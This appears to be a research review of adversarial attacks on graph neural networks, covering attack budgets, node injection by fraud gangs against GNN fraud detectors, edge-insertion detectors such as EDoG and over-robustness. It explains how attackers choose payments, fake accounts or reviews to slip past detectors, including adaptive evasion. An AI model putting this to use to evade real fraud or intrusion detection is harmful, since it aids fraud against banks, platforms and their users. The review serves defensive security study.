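An attacker on a social network may control a few bots but is unlikely to control a celebrity's account. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) models this by barring the attacker from changing the best-connected nodes and allowing changes to only 1% of all nodes. The attacker must choose which nodes to change, and can see the graph but not the model's weights or predictions.

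They rank nodes using random walks. One walker starts at every node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour or stays put. A node's importance score is the number of walkers expected to end up there. In the earlier chain of payments, C–T–B–D–E, the score after two steps is 1.14 for T and 0.81 for C. Ma and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected increase in a GCN's loss from a small change to a node's features is proportional to this score.

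Choosing the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss but caused relatively few new errors, because those nodes often influenced the same neighbours. A corrected version avoids picking nodes that are close together and stops counting nodes that earlier choices have probably already affected.

The table shows accuracy on Cora when the best-connected 10% of nodes were off limits. JKNet is a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers.

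| Nodes changed | GCN (2 layers) | JKNet (7 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| Random nodes | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| Highest degree | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| Highest random-walk score | 79.5% | 71.2% |
| Highest corrected score | 78.5% | 52.7% |

Changing about 27 nodes lowered the GCN's accuracy by seven points, or roughly seven errors per changed node. Picking the best-connected permitted nodes worked as well against the GCN as using the corrected score. The correction made a large difference against JKNet, whose seven layers can carry a change much further. When Ma and colleagues barred changes to the top 30% of nodes, the corrected attack was weaker but still lowered JKNet's accuracy to 59.1%.

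These attacks changed node features, not edges, so they don't show what the same attackers could do by changing a few edges. The attackers also had some information from the model, because Ma and colleagues used its gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which features to change and in which direction. They meant this as a substitute for an attacker's knowledge of the subject.

*GAIM* (2024) also treats the attack as a choice of influential nodes and makes no queries, but relies on a surrogate.

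### What attackers can change in practice

In a deployed system, an attacker's access depends on what the edges represent:

| Use | What an edge means | What an attacker can add | What an attacker can't easily remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Money passed between two accounts | Payments from their own accounts, at the price of the money and any fees | Past payments, which stay in the records |
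| Review fraud | Two reviews share an author, or a product and a month or rating | New reviews, each of which can create many edges | Other people's reviews |
| Social bots | One account follows, answers or shares another | Follows and replies from their own accounts, often for free | Links between other users |
| Malware detection | One function in a program calls another | Extra calls that don't affect what the program does | Calls that the malware needs to work |
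| Network intrusion detection | Two machines exchanged data | Connections from machines they control | Other machines' traffic, or connections the attack needs |

In most of these cases, adding edges is easier than deleting them. Attackers lose little by only adding edges, because additions are also far more effective against a GCN. A fraudster who wants to disguise an account usually controls it, and so can attack it directly instead of relying on an influencer attack, which is weaker.

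Finding the right partner is harder. Social networks often make public who follows whom, but a bank customer normally sees only their own payments. Surrogate attacks, STACK and the random-walk method all need the wider graph. The bandit attack doesn't, but it needs scores that a bank has no reason to give customers. A fraudster outside the bank therefore knows less than the attackers in most of these experiments, though an employee or a large group of accomplices could know more.

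Some edges also cost the attacker more to flip than others. Wang and colleagues gave each flip a random cost between 1 and 5 and limited the total to 25. The attacker could make at most five flips, so the total could never exceed that limit. In a separate test on Citeseer with a limit of 20, allowing six flips instead of four did not make the attack more successful.

### Adding new accounts

An attacker can also create new nodes and link them to existing ones, a method known as node injection. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) argue in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* that this is more realistic than changing edges, because altering existing structure takes privileged access. Mu and colleagues chose edge flips instead, partly because node injection can't delete edges and may need many links if the new nodes are at the periphery of the graph. The disagreement is smaller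 than it seems, because only some edge changes need privileged access. Paying a stranger from an existing account adds an edge without it, whereas deleting a payment between two strangers would require it.

Wan and colleagues tested injection on a GCN that detects fake news on Twitter. Each graph represented one discussion, with accounts as nodes and replies and retweets as edges. The attacker couldn't alter existing accounts or posts, but could add new accounts, up to 5% of the nodes. Each new account could have no more links than the average existing one.

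The attack reduced the detector's effectiveness by about a third. Random injection also did reasonably well, because most discussions were small enough for it to try nearly every option. The new accounts almost never replied to the original post. They connected to accounts at the fringe of the discussion, which had few links. Nettack also tended to choose nodes like these on dense graphs.

### Fraud gangs

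Choi and colleagues studied groups of fraudsters who work together to hide from a detector. The study used three graphs: news articles linked when the same Twitter users shared them, reviews from Yelp, and medical insurance claims from an unnamed insurer. A "gang" was a group of fraudulent nodes with something in common, such as fake reviews by the same user. To hide a gang, the attack added fake nodes, using a model called MonTi to choose their features and edges.

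| Average per gang | News articles | Reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent nodes to hide (test gangs) | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Fake nodes added | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Edges added | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |
| Share of all edges | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

These attacks changed only a small share of the graph, but hiding about five fake reviews still took more than 2,000 new edges.

The gangs had the graph and some labels but didn't know the detector, so they trained a GCN as a surrogate. The attack's targets were three GNNs designed to detect fraud. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which neighbours to use, while GAGA combines neighbours in groups. The table gives the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector labelled as honest, before and after the attack.

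| Detector | News articles | Reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The attack transferred well to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on two of the graphs, although both had already missed many fraudulent nodes there. It worked less well on GAGA, especially on reviews. On insurance claims, where the gangs had far fewer edges to add, all three detectors still caught most of the fraud, but an ordinary GCN went from missing 27.7% of fraudulent claims to missing 99.5%.

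The choice of edges explains only part of these results. When Choi and colleagues replaced MonTi's edges in the news graph with random ones among the same groups of nodes, CARE-GNN still missed 79.6% of the fraudulent nodes, compared with 88.8% for the full attack in that test. GAGA missed 39.3% with random edges and 43.7% with the full attack. The features of the fake nodes mattered much more for GAGA, which missed only 25.7% when those features were copied from random real nodes.

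Choi and colleagues conclude that larger gangs are a greater threat. In the news graph, the attack raised the share of fraudulent nodes that CARE-GNN missed from 48.0% to 58.7% for the smallest gangs and from 55.0% to 98.7% for the largest. But the attack budget also grew with a gang's size, which they measured by counting its fraudulent nodes and all their neighbours. By their formula, the smallest gangs could add one fake node each, while the largest could add at least 50 each. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a gang's size from that of its budget.

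MonTi could also link a fake node to any of its candidate nodes, which is more freedom than a real gang would have. On Yelp, a new review gets its edges automatically from its author, product, date and rating, so a spammer can choose which product to review but not which of that product's reviews to link to.

### Real systems and real attacks

Companies use GNNs in products. Pinterest's engineers reported in 2018 that they had deployed one to recommend images. In the same year, researchers at Ant Financial described a GNN for detecting malicious accounts on Alipay, its payment service. These reports don't show how much an outsider could change a decision by adding links. A fraud team may also use fixed rules, other models and human reviewers.

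The applied studies described here are weaker evidence of deployment. The insurer in the fraud-gang study provided real claims and advice on how to group them, and the telecom graph came from real call records. In both studies, the researchers trained the detectors themselves and simulated the attacks on recorded data.

None of these studies documents a real attack in which someone calculated which edges would mislead a deployed GNN. People do create false links for gain, but in simpler ways that require no knowledge of a GNN. Choi and colleagues note that fraudsters often connect to honest users or imitate them, and developers designed detectors such as CARE-GNN to cope with this. Xu and colleagues point to link farms, groups of web pages that link to each other to rise in search results, and to attacks that use many fake identities.

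The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The operator may never notice a successful attack. Even an operator that catches an attack may see only a fraudster making a few odd payments, with no sign of how the fraudster chose them.

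## Are a few changed edges harder to detect?

That depends on whether the detector examines the whole graph or individual neighbourhoods. Adding or removing one or two edges hardly changes any statistic of the whole graph, but it can greatly change the neighbourhood of a node with few edges. In *EDoG*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) found that a single inserted edge was easier to tell from genuine edges than one of several inserted at the same target. Such a signal is hard to act on, because a large graph has so many genuine edges that false alarms can easily outnumber the malicious edges found.

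Papers often treat a small change as unnoticeable by definition. According to *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), most attacks define "imperceptible" by a limit on the number of flips or by a preset distribution, such as a power law.

### Two bad edges among thousands

Suppose an attacker adds two edges to Cora-ML, which has 7,981 genuine ones, and a detector catches both but also wrongly flags 1% of the genuine edges. About 80 of the 82 alarms are then false, so only about one in 41 points to a malicious edge. If the attacker had instead added 399 edges, or 5% of the genuine number, and the detector had caught them all with the same false alarm rate, 399 of about 479 alarms would be correct.

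Having few changed edges therefore makes a sparse attack harder to detect, even if each edge looks as odd as one in a larger attack. The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the graph. The same detector would raise 100,000 false alarms in a payment graph with ten million edges.

An investigator who already has a reason to look at one account faces far fewer false alarms. If the account has eight genuine edges, a 1% error rate per edge produces a false alarm only about one time in 13.

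Deleted edges are harder to detect than added ones because the detector has no edge to score. It would have to check every pair of nodes without an edge. Cora-ML has 3.9 million such pairs, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce 39,000 false alarms. Xu and colleagues tested only additions.

They also assumed that the defender sees only the changed graph, since comparing it with the original would make the task trivial. A bank with dated records can make a similar comparison by listing every edge that has disappeared since yesterday and scoring only the new ones. The task still wouldn't be trivial, because nearly all new payments are genuine, but the bank would have far fewer edges to check.

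### Nettack's degree test

Zügner and colleagues argued that limiting the number of flips might not be enough to keep an attack unnoticeable, especially when a target takes many flips. To keep the changed graph realistic, Nettack also checks its degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have each degree. In many real networks this roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). Nettack tests whether one power law describes the degrees before and after the attack about as well as two separate ones.

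If we treat degrees as continuous and count only nodes with degree d_min or more, the density is (α − 1) d_min^(α−1) d^(−α). For n nodes, the log-likelihood is then

l = n log(α − 1) + n(α − 1) log d_min − α Σ log d_i

The formula that Zügner and colleagues printed doesn't follow from this density. It has α in place of α − 1 throughout, and it adds the last term instead of subtracting it.

Nettack estimates α three times: for the original degrees, for the changed degrees, and for both lists combined. It then calculates

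Λ = 2 [l(original) + l(changed) − l(combined)]

A larger Λ means that two power laws fit noticeably better than one. Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

This cutoff is much stricter than the conventional one, which is about 3.84. If someone drew two independent lists of degrees from the same power law, Λ would exceed the stricter cutoff 95% of the time. But almost every node has the same degree in both lists here, so they aren't independent, and the 95% isn't the chance of catching an attack. The cutoff also has its intended meaning only if the software uses the correct likelihood.

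For example, in a graph of 2,000 nodes where d_min is 1, the logarithm of the degree averages 1 and α is fitted by maximum likelihood, the test accepts about four new edges if each joins a different node of degree three to a different node of degree one. It accepts about 40 if each joins two nodes of degree 20, because one more edge changes the logarithm of a large degree less. The test therefore restricts links to poorly connected nodes most, and those are often the attacker's best choice.

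Nettack still misled its surrogate model with the test in place. When Zügner and colleagues switched the test off, Λ kept rising as the attack made more flips.

The test depends only on node degrees, not on which nodes are linked. If an attacker deletes the edges a–b and c–d and adds a–c and b–d, every node keeps its degree and Λ is exactly zero, even if all four nodes now have a neighbour from the wrong class. The test also treats the target like any other node, so doubling the target's degree from two to four adds only log 2 to a sum over the whole graph.

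*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still describes Nettack's constraints as keeping changes unnoticeable to detection mechanisms. The edge constraint does this only for mechanisms that check the overall degree distribution.

### Degree assortativity

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, introduced the SGA attack along with another way to measure an attack's effect on the graph. Degree assortativity, r, is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It is positive if well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, and negative if they tend to link to poorly connected ones. The degree assortativity change, or DAC, is

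DAC = average of |r_before − r_after| / r_before

The average is over the targets, each attacked separately on the original graph. Li and colleagues used 1,000 targets per graph and a budget equal to each target's degree.

| Graph | Nettack, direct | Nettack, influencer | SGA, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Cora | 0.14% | 0.094% | 0.17% |
| Pubmed | 0.13% | 0.081% | 0.18% |
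| Reddit | – | – | 0.00025% |

Unlike Nettack's test, DAC usually detects a swap such as replacing edges a–b and c–d with a–c and b–d, because the swap changes which node degrees are paired. DAC still doesn't account for what kinds of nodes the edges connect.

In a large graph, a whole-graph statistic may barely change even when an attack flips many edges. Reddit has 11.7 million edges and an average degree of about 100, so the attack could flip roughly 100 edges per target, yet r changed by only a few millionths of its value.

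The values are hard to compare across graphs. Citeseer's are about 20 times Cora's, although the two graphs are similar in size. This may be because the formula divides by r, so a small change produces a large DAC when r is close to zero.

Influencer attacks had a lower DAC than direct attacks but were much less effective. On Cora, a retrained GCN correctly classified 2.4% of the targets after Nettack's direct attack and 56.4% after its influencer attack.

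### What changes around the target

If a node has two neighbours and an attacker adds one edge, the new neighbour makes up a third of its neighbourhood. To mislead a GCN, the attacker usually also has to pick a neighbour unlike the existing ones, so the change is often conspicuous to anyone who looks at that node.

Bahi notes that attacks concentrate on edges between dissimilar nodes, so a detector can compare the features at the two ends of each edge. *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data* (Wu et al., 2019) reported that a graph under a targeted attack differs statistically from a clean one, and based a detection method on the difference. If the features are words, one simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them in common, score 4/36, or 0.11. A detector can flag linked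 papers that score zero, but it will also flag genuine citations between papers on different subjects.

Attack edges can also be in unusual positions in the graph. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares changed and unchanged edges on ten structural measures, after attacks by Nettack and Metattack among others. The changed edges scored higher on most measures, especially betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths run through an edge or node. This makes sense if an attack links two groups that had few connections, because the new edge becomes a shortcut between them. *DeepInsight* (2021) similarly links different attacks to distinct changes in network properties. But a difference in averages doesn't show how many genuine edges look just as unusual.

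### Detecting an attacked node

Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, tested a simple detector for nodes that Nettack had attacked. It measures how much a GCN's class probabilities differ among a node's neighbours by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of neighbours. This divergence is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A second version compares the node itself with its neighbours.

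Suppose that, in the earlier examples of the fraudulent account, the GCN gives every accomplice a 0.9 probability of being fraudulent and every honest-looking account a probability of 0.1. The divergence between an accomplice and an honest-looking account is then 1.76.

| Target's neighbours | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| 2 accomplices | 0 |
| 2 accomplices and 1 honest-looking account | 1.17 |
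| 10 accomplices and 1 honest-looking account | 0.32 |
| 10 accomplices and 3 honest-looking accounts | 0.68 |

One payment leaves a weaker trace at the account with ten accomplices, but disguising that account took three payments, which leave a clearer trace.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the log scores of unattacked nodes and chose a threshold that only a certain share of those scores should exceed. With a false alarm rate below 15%, the detector flagged 79.5% of the attacked nodes in Cora-ML, 88.5% in Citeseer and 77.5% in PolBlogs. Disagreement among a node's neighbours was a better signal than disagreement between the node and its neighbours.

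These rates probably don't apply to one- or two-edge attacks, because the random attacks in the same study had a budget of the target's degree plus two, and Nettack presumably had the same. The rates also look less impressive when only one node in the graph is attacked. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes, a 15% false alarm rate would flag about 420 clean nodes, with a four-in-five chance of also flagging the attacked one.

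The detector did worse against Metattack, which spreads its flips over the graph instead of concentrating them at one target. The better version of the detector reached an AUC of 0.72 on Cora-ML and 0.73 on Citeseer. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked node scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

*Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, added a test for whether someone has tampered with a given set of nodes. This could help an investigator who suspects a group of accounts, since evidence too weak to flag one account may be strong enough when combined across twenty. The researchers also applied their method to a real network of Bitcoin transactions.

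### Detecting an inserted edge

An investigator who knows that an account is suspicious may still want to know which of its edges is false. EDoG, the detector by Xu and colleagues, gives every edge a score by combining three methods:

- A link predictor learns which pairs of nodes are usually linked and gives low scores to edges that don't fit.
- A graph generator learns to rebuild small parts of the graph one edge at a time. It trains on the two-hop neighbourhood of each node. When the attacker had inserted one edge, more than 99% of these neighbourhoods were clean, so the generator learned almost entirely from genuine edges.
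- An outlier detector looks for edges whose ends have an unusual mix of predicted classes around them. EDoG uses it only if the two nodes have more than six edges between them in total.

The table shows average AUCs on Cora, Citeseer and a company's graph. The first row shows an older detector that uses five simple features, such as the number of shared neighbours. The Katz index counts the routes between two nodes and gives short ones more weight.

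| Detector | One edge | Several at the target | Several elsewhere | 5% of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Katz index | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| EDoG | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

All three detectors did best against the single edge, so fewer changes are not always harder to spot. Xu and colleagues explain that malicious edges can make each other look normal. If a node has three neighbours in one class, a single new neighbour from another class looks out of place, but three new neighbours from that other class do not.

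This cover is strongest at well-connected nodes, where the budget in these tests allowed more new edges. When the attacker added several edges at a target in Cora, the AUC of the Katz index fell from 0.80 for targets with at most five edges to 0.39 for targets with more than 15. But so many new edges also give the target an unusual mix of neighbouring classes, which the outlier detector can detect with an AUC of 0.91 for targets with more than 15 edges.

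The evidence for single edges is limited because it comes from ten targets per graph, and the attack had succeeded on all of them. The simple Katz index also did almost as well as EDoG on these targets.

Even with an AUC of 0.86, an average of 14% of genuine edges look more suspicious than the malicious one. Cora has 5,429 edges in this test, so an investigator who checked the most suspicious edges first would go through about 750 genuine edges before reaching it. The 5% attack on the same graph adds 271 edges. Each is harder to recognise, but an investigator picking edges at random would find one in about 21 tries. A larger attack is therefore easier to notice, although finding every edge responsible is harder.

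More checks can reduce the false alarms. *Graph Agent Network* (2023) describes a detector that first flags edges with unusual attention scores, then uses the nodes' degrees and the confidence of neighbouring predictions to clear some of them. Against Metattack, the extra checks cleared many false alarms but few malicious edges.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker runs EDoG on the clean graph and then inserts only edges from the least suspicious quarter. The table shows how often a single-edge attack succeeded.

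| Graph | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5% | 7.0% |
| Citeseer | 46.3% | 21.7% |
| Company graph | 24.6% | 14.6% |

Avoiding suspicious edges weakened the attack, but it still worked on a fifth of the Citeseer targets. A fixed cutoff is also a crude way to avoid detection. A better attacker could weigh each edge's effect on the prediction against its suspicion score, and might find edges just outside the permitted quarter that have a much larger effect.

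An attacker who creates new nodes has more freedom, because they can choose the nodes' features as well as their links. According to *PEANUT* (2026), an injection attack called AGIA makes new nodes match the homophily around them, so they are less noticeable and the attack still succeeds.

Among existing accounts, less conspicuous ones usually have less effect, so the attacker needs to link to more of them. In the example with two accomplices, one payment was enough when the recipient had s = −1.5 and one earlier link. If the fraudster instead pays accounts with s = −0.5, each also with one earlier link, two payments leave the sum at 0.094 and a third lowers it to −0.215. Each of these three edges looks more ordinary than the single edge they replace, but together they more than double the fraudster's number of payments.

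### Three meanings of "unnoticeable"

An attack can be unnoticeable because it flips few edges, because it leaves chosen statistics almost unchanged, or because its changes look plausible to someone who knows the field. It can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Adding a citation from a 1995 paper to a 2005 paper flips one edge and barely affects the degree distribution, but a librarian would immediately see that it is impossible. Adding a hundred payments to a supermarket would require a large budget in most experiments, but the payments would look normal to a bank.

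Nettack has a plausibility rule for features but not for edges, so it can add an impossible citation. It adds a word to a paper only if that word has often appeared alongside the words already there. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, although the words were rare or absent in those classes.

Research on network intrusion comes closer to the third meaning. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests detectors against structural attacks meant to be realistic for an intruder. But its "detection rate" is the share of malicious samples the model still recognises, so a high rate doesn't mean anyone noticed the altered connections.

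Researchers have checked the first two meanings by computer, on recorded or artificial graphs. Zügner and colleagues based their strict cutoff on how they expected a human investigator to reason, but didn't show the altered graphs to one. Xu and colleagues came closest to a company's own systems with their third graph, which contained 719 of a company's transaction rules and had an edge between rules that often fired together. The task was to recognise temporary test rules. EDoG scored very well on this graph, but the researchers simulated the attacks offline. None of these researchers asked fraud analysts, moderators or network administrators to find the changed edges, or measured how often a running service caught them.

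## How should an attack budget be set in a threat model?

A threat model describes the attacker a system should withstand, including what they know and can change. Researchers have mostly set the budget by convention, as a fixed number of flips, a number based on the target's degree, or a share of all edges. It is more useful to base the budget on what a particular attacker could change, with one limit for each node and another for the whole graph. The budget must also be small enough that the original label is still correct after the attack.

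### The same budget on different nodes and graphs

The table shows how many flips common budgets allow at a single target.

| Budget | Target with 2 edges | Target with 100 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Five flips | 5 | 5 |
| Half the degree | 1 | 50 |
| The degree | 2 | 100 |
| Degree plus two | 4 | 102 |
| 5% of all edges in Cora-ML, with no local limit | up to 399 | up to 399 |

A fixed budget of five edge flips can be more than twice the number of edges at a low-degree target, but few for a high-degree one. A budget based on degree allows a similar relative change at both, but the hundred flips it might allow at a high-degree target may be far more than a real attacker could make.

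*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) calls a budget small to moderate if it allows changes to at most half the target's neighbourhood, and large if it allows up to the whole neighbourhood. For a node with one edge, half the neighbourhood is less than one flip, so a limit of half the degree, read strictly, would rule out even a single payment from a new account.

Percentage budgets allow more flips per node on denser graphs. Changing 5% of the edges means 399 flips on Cora-ML but 836 on PolBlogs, which has fewer than half as many nodes but about five times the average degree.

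Attacking a node also tends to take more flips in a dense graph. MiBTack averages 1.3 flips per target on Cora and 7.8 on PolBlogs. At those rates, a 5% budget could mislead the model on about 300 nodes in Cora-ML (11% of all nodes) and 107 in PolBlogs (9%). These estimates are rough because the 1.3 comes from a different version of Cora and flips can interact.

### Why a global budget also needs a local limit

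An attacker limited only by a global budget can concentrate edge flips anywhere in the graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, while a 5% budget allows hundreds of changes. It gives the number as 798, apparently counting each edge twice, so the budget is probably 399 flips. Replacing both neighbours of a two-edge node takes four flips, so 399 flips could give about 100 such nodes entirely new neighbourhoods.

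A local limit, which caps the number of edge changes at each node, prevents an attacker from replacing all of a node's edges only if it is tight enough. Nettack's first tests used a budget of the target's degree plus two, which lets an attacker delete all of the target's edges and add two new ones. Local limits also matter when a defender trains a model on attacked graphs, because without them the model may learn to ignore the graph almost entirely.

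### Has the model made a mistake, or has the right answer changed?

Suppose the only evidence about a node's class is that its two neighbours belong to class A. If an attacker replaces them with two neighbours from class B, it is reasonable for a model to change its prediction to B, but most attack papers would count that change as a successful attack.

Dai and colleagues could check the right answer after every flip in their artificial counting task, which isn't possible with citation or payment graphs. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses the same kind of check for counts of small patterns, such as cycles of four nodes, and includes attacks limited to flips that leave the count unchanged.

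Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by generating artificial graphs. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. The average numbers of same-class and different-class neighbours per node are therefore about the same as in Cora.

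Each node also has 21 features. K sets how far apart the two classes' average features are, in standard deviations. At K = 0.1 the features are almost useless, and the best possible classifier that ignores the edges is right 50.8% of the time. At K = 5 it is right 99.3% of the time, so the edges hardly matter.

Because Gosch and colleagues know these probabilities, they can calculate which class is more likely for any node, before and after an attack. If the two classes are equally large, the log-odds of class A over class B are

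log-odds = evidence from features + 1.44 × (neighbours in A − neighbours in B)

The number 1.44 is log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))], where p and q are the two edge probabilities. Adding a neighbour from class B lowers the log-odds by 1.44, whatever the neighbour's features or degree. Deleting a neighbour from class A has the same effect.

A node with three neighbours in class A, one in class B and uninformative features has log-odds of 2.88, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. After one new link to a B node, A is still about four times as likely. After two the classes are tied, and after three B is more likely. A GCN that switches to B after one new link is therefore wrong, as is one that still predicts A after three. Gosch and colleagues call the second error over-robustness.

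### How often common budgets change the right answer

Gosch and colleagues added new nodes to these graphs one at a time and linked each to nodes from the other class. The table shows how often this changed the new node's most likely class.

| Links added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% |
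| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% |
| The node's degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% |
| Degree plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% |

The percentages are shares of nodes, not of the changed graphs a budget permits. A figure of 99.4% means that for almost every node, the budget allows at least one changed graph in which the node's correct label is different. A model that never changed its predictions under that budget would be wrong about almost every node after this attack.

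Nettack's own changes often had the same effect. When it used its whole budget of degree plus two, it changed the most likely class for 90.1% of nodes at K = 1. Its degree test made almost no difference to the amount of over-robustness in a second set of artificial graphs, whose degrees follow a power law.

This is much less of a problem for attacks with one flip. Even at K = 0.1, a single flip changed the most likely class for only about 14% of nodes. In the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues, one flip changed the GCN's prediction for almost 80% of nodes in Cora. If Cora behaves at all like these artificial graphs, most of those changes were real mistakes by the model.

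### Measuring over-robustness

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues first count how many flips a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree, and average over the nodes. They then repeat the calculation but stop counting when the most likely class changes. If the first average is R and the second is R′, over-robustness is

1 − R′/R

Suppose a model's prediction for a node with four edges stays the same through four edge flips, but the node's correct label changes at the third. Only the first two flips should count toward robustness, so half of the model's apparent robustness at that node is over-robustness.

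The next table shows the results with a budget equal to the target's degree. The "similar nodes" attack links the target to the nodes from the other class whose features are closest to its own. GR-BCD is a greedy version of PR-BCD that uses gradients from the model under attack.

| Attack | GCN, K = 0.5 | GCN with label propagation, K = 0.5 | GCN, K = 2 | GCN with label propagation, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
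| Similar nodes | 30.3% | 20.9% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| DICE | 29.2% | 20.0% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Much of the robustness measured with weak attacks was over-robustness, meaning that the GCN kept its prediction even after the correct label had changed. Strong attacks usually mislead the GCN before the correct label changes, so their results include less over-robustness.

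Label propagation reduced over-robustness in every row. It starts with the known labels and the GCN's predictions for unlabelled nodes, then repeatedly averages these values over neighbours. This helps because a GCN classifies a node using its neighbours' features but not their labels. If an account deals with three confirmed fraudsters whose features look honest, the GCN has little evidence of fraud, while label propagation uses all three labels as evidence. At K = 0.5, label propagation also raised the GCN's accuracy without an attack from 71.5% to 86.1%.

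Over-robustness can also matter for security. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an ordinary social media account and uses it for malicious activity. An over-robust model would keep classifying the account as legitimate because of its old features, even after its connections had changed completely.

### Do these results carry over to real graphs?

Nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate the right answer on real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for signs of over-robustness there. On Cora-ML, half the GCN's predictions for nodes with a single edge withstood more than ten new links to similar nodes from another class. They suspect that the most extreme cases are over-robust but can't prove it. Adding label propagation made such predictions easier to change and left accuracy about the same, which fits their suspicion.

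The artificial graphs are also much simpler than real ones. All neighbours from the same class provide equal evidence, whereas in a bank's data, sharing a phone with a known fraudster is stronger evidence of fraud than buying from the same shop. The experiments applied label propagation to artificial nodes whose neighbours had known labels, but a bank has investigated only a small share of its accounts. The experiments also don't cover poisoning.

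A deeper difficulty is defining the right answer. In the artificial graphs, it is the most likely class given the features and edges. But a fraudster who pays twenty honest people is still a fraudster, even if the payments make the account look honest to any reasonable observer. A model that clears the account has missed a fraud, although no model with the same data could be expected to do better. The bank would need other evidence, such as complaints from victims. So a large attack budget may make fraud impossible to detect from the graph data, even if the true label stays the same.

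These doubts apply more to the size of the effect than to comparisons between models. The usual measure and the corrected one ranked models in much the same order under strong attacks, but not under DICE. Label propagation on its own looked like the least robust method under the usual measure, but after the correction it was the most robust at K = 0.5 and below.

### Reporting a curve instead of one number

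A test with a fixed budget measures the share of nodes misclassified at only that budget, say five flips. The minimum-budget approach of Zhang and colleagues gives a number of flips for each node, which can be used to plot the share of nodes misclassified against the number of flips allowed.

Suppose the smallest successful attacks on nine accounts take 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 flips, and no attack works on a tenth account. A test with a budget of five flips would show that seven accounts can be attacked successfully. A curve of successful attacks against budget would also show that three of the seven need only one flip, and that raising the budget from five to twelve adds only two more accounts. The average number of flips would not show this, and it would have to leave out the tenth account.

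Two models' curves can also cross. One model might misclassify 30% of its nodes after one flip and 40% after five, while another misclassifies 10% and then 80%. The second is more robust to one flip but less robust to five. Ngo and colleagues' figures for one to five flips are a short version of such a curve.

The curve also helps when an attack may have changed a node's correct label. Readers who doubt that a node with two edges keeps its label after four edge flips can ignore that part of the curve, but they can't separate such cases out of a single result at a budget of degree plus two.

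The minimums found by a search are upper bounds, so more nodes could be lost at each budget than the measured curve shows. Global attacks still need a separate test for each total budget, because flips for different targets interact.

### What limits the attacker?

Some edge flips take an attacker more effort than others, and some are impossible. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) defines an attack by a set F of edges that the attacker can change, a global budget Δ, and a local budget δ for each node. If F contains only existing edges, for example, the attacker can delete edges but not add them.

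*When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (2026) limits the total cost of edge flips instead of their number. Each kind of relation has one cost for adding an edge and another for deleting one, and a fraudulent node can make any changes whose total cost is at most B. Members of a gang can share a budget. Doubling every cost and the budget allows exactly the same attacks, so a defender needs only an estimate of how many changes of each kind the attacker's budget would cover, not the exact costs.

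When one action creates several edges, counting actions makes more sense than counting edges. If a spammer assigns a fake review to a different user, the review loses all its links to the first user's reviews and gains links to the second user's. The same work treats this as one change and rebuilds all the affected edges together.

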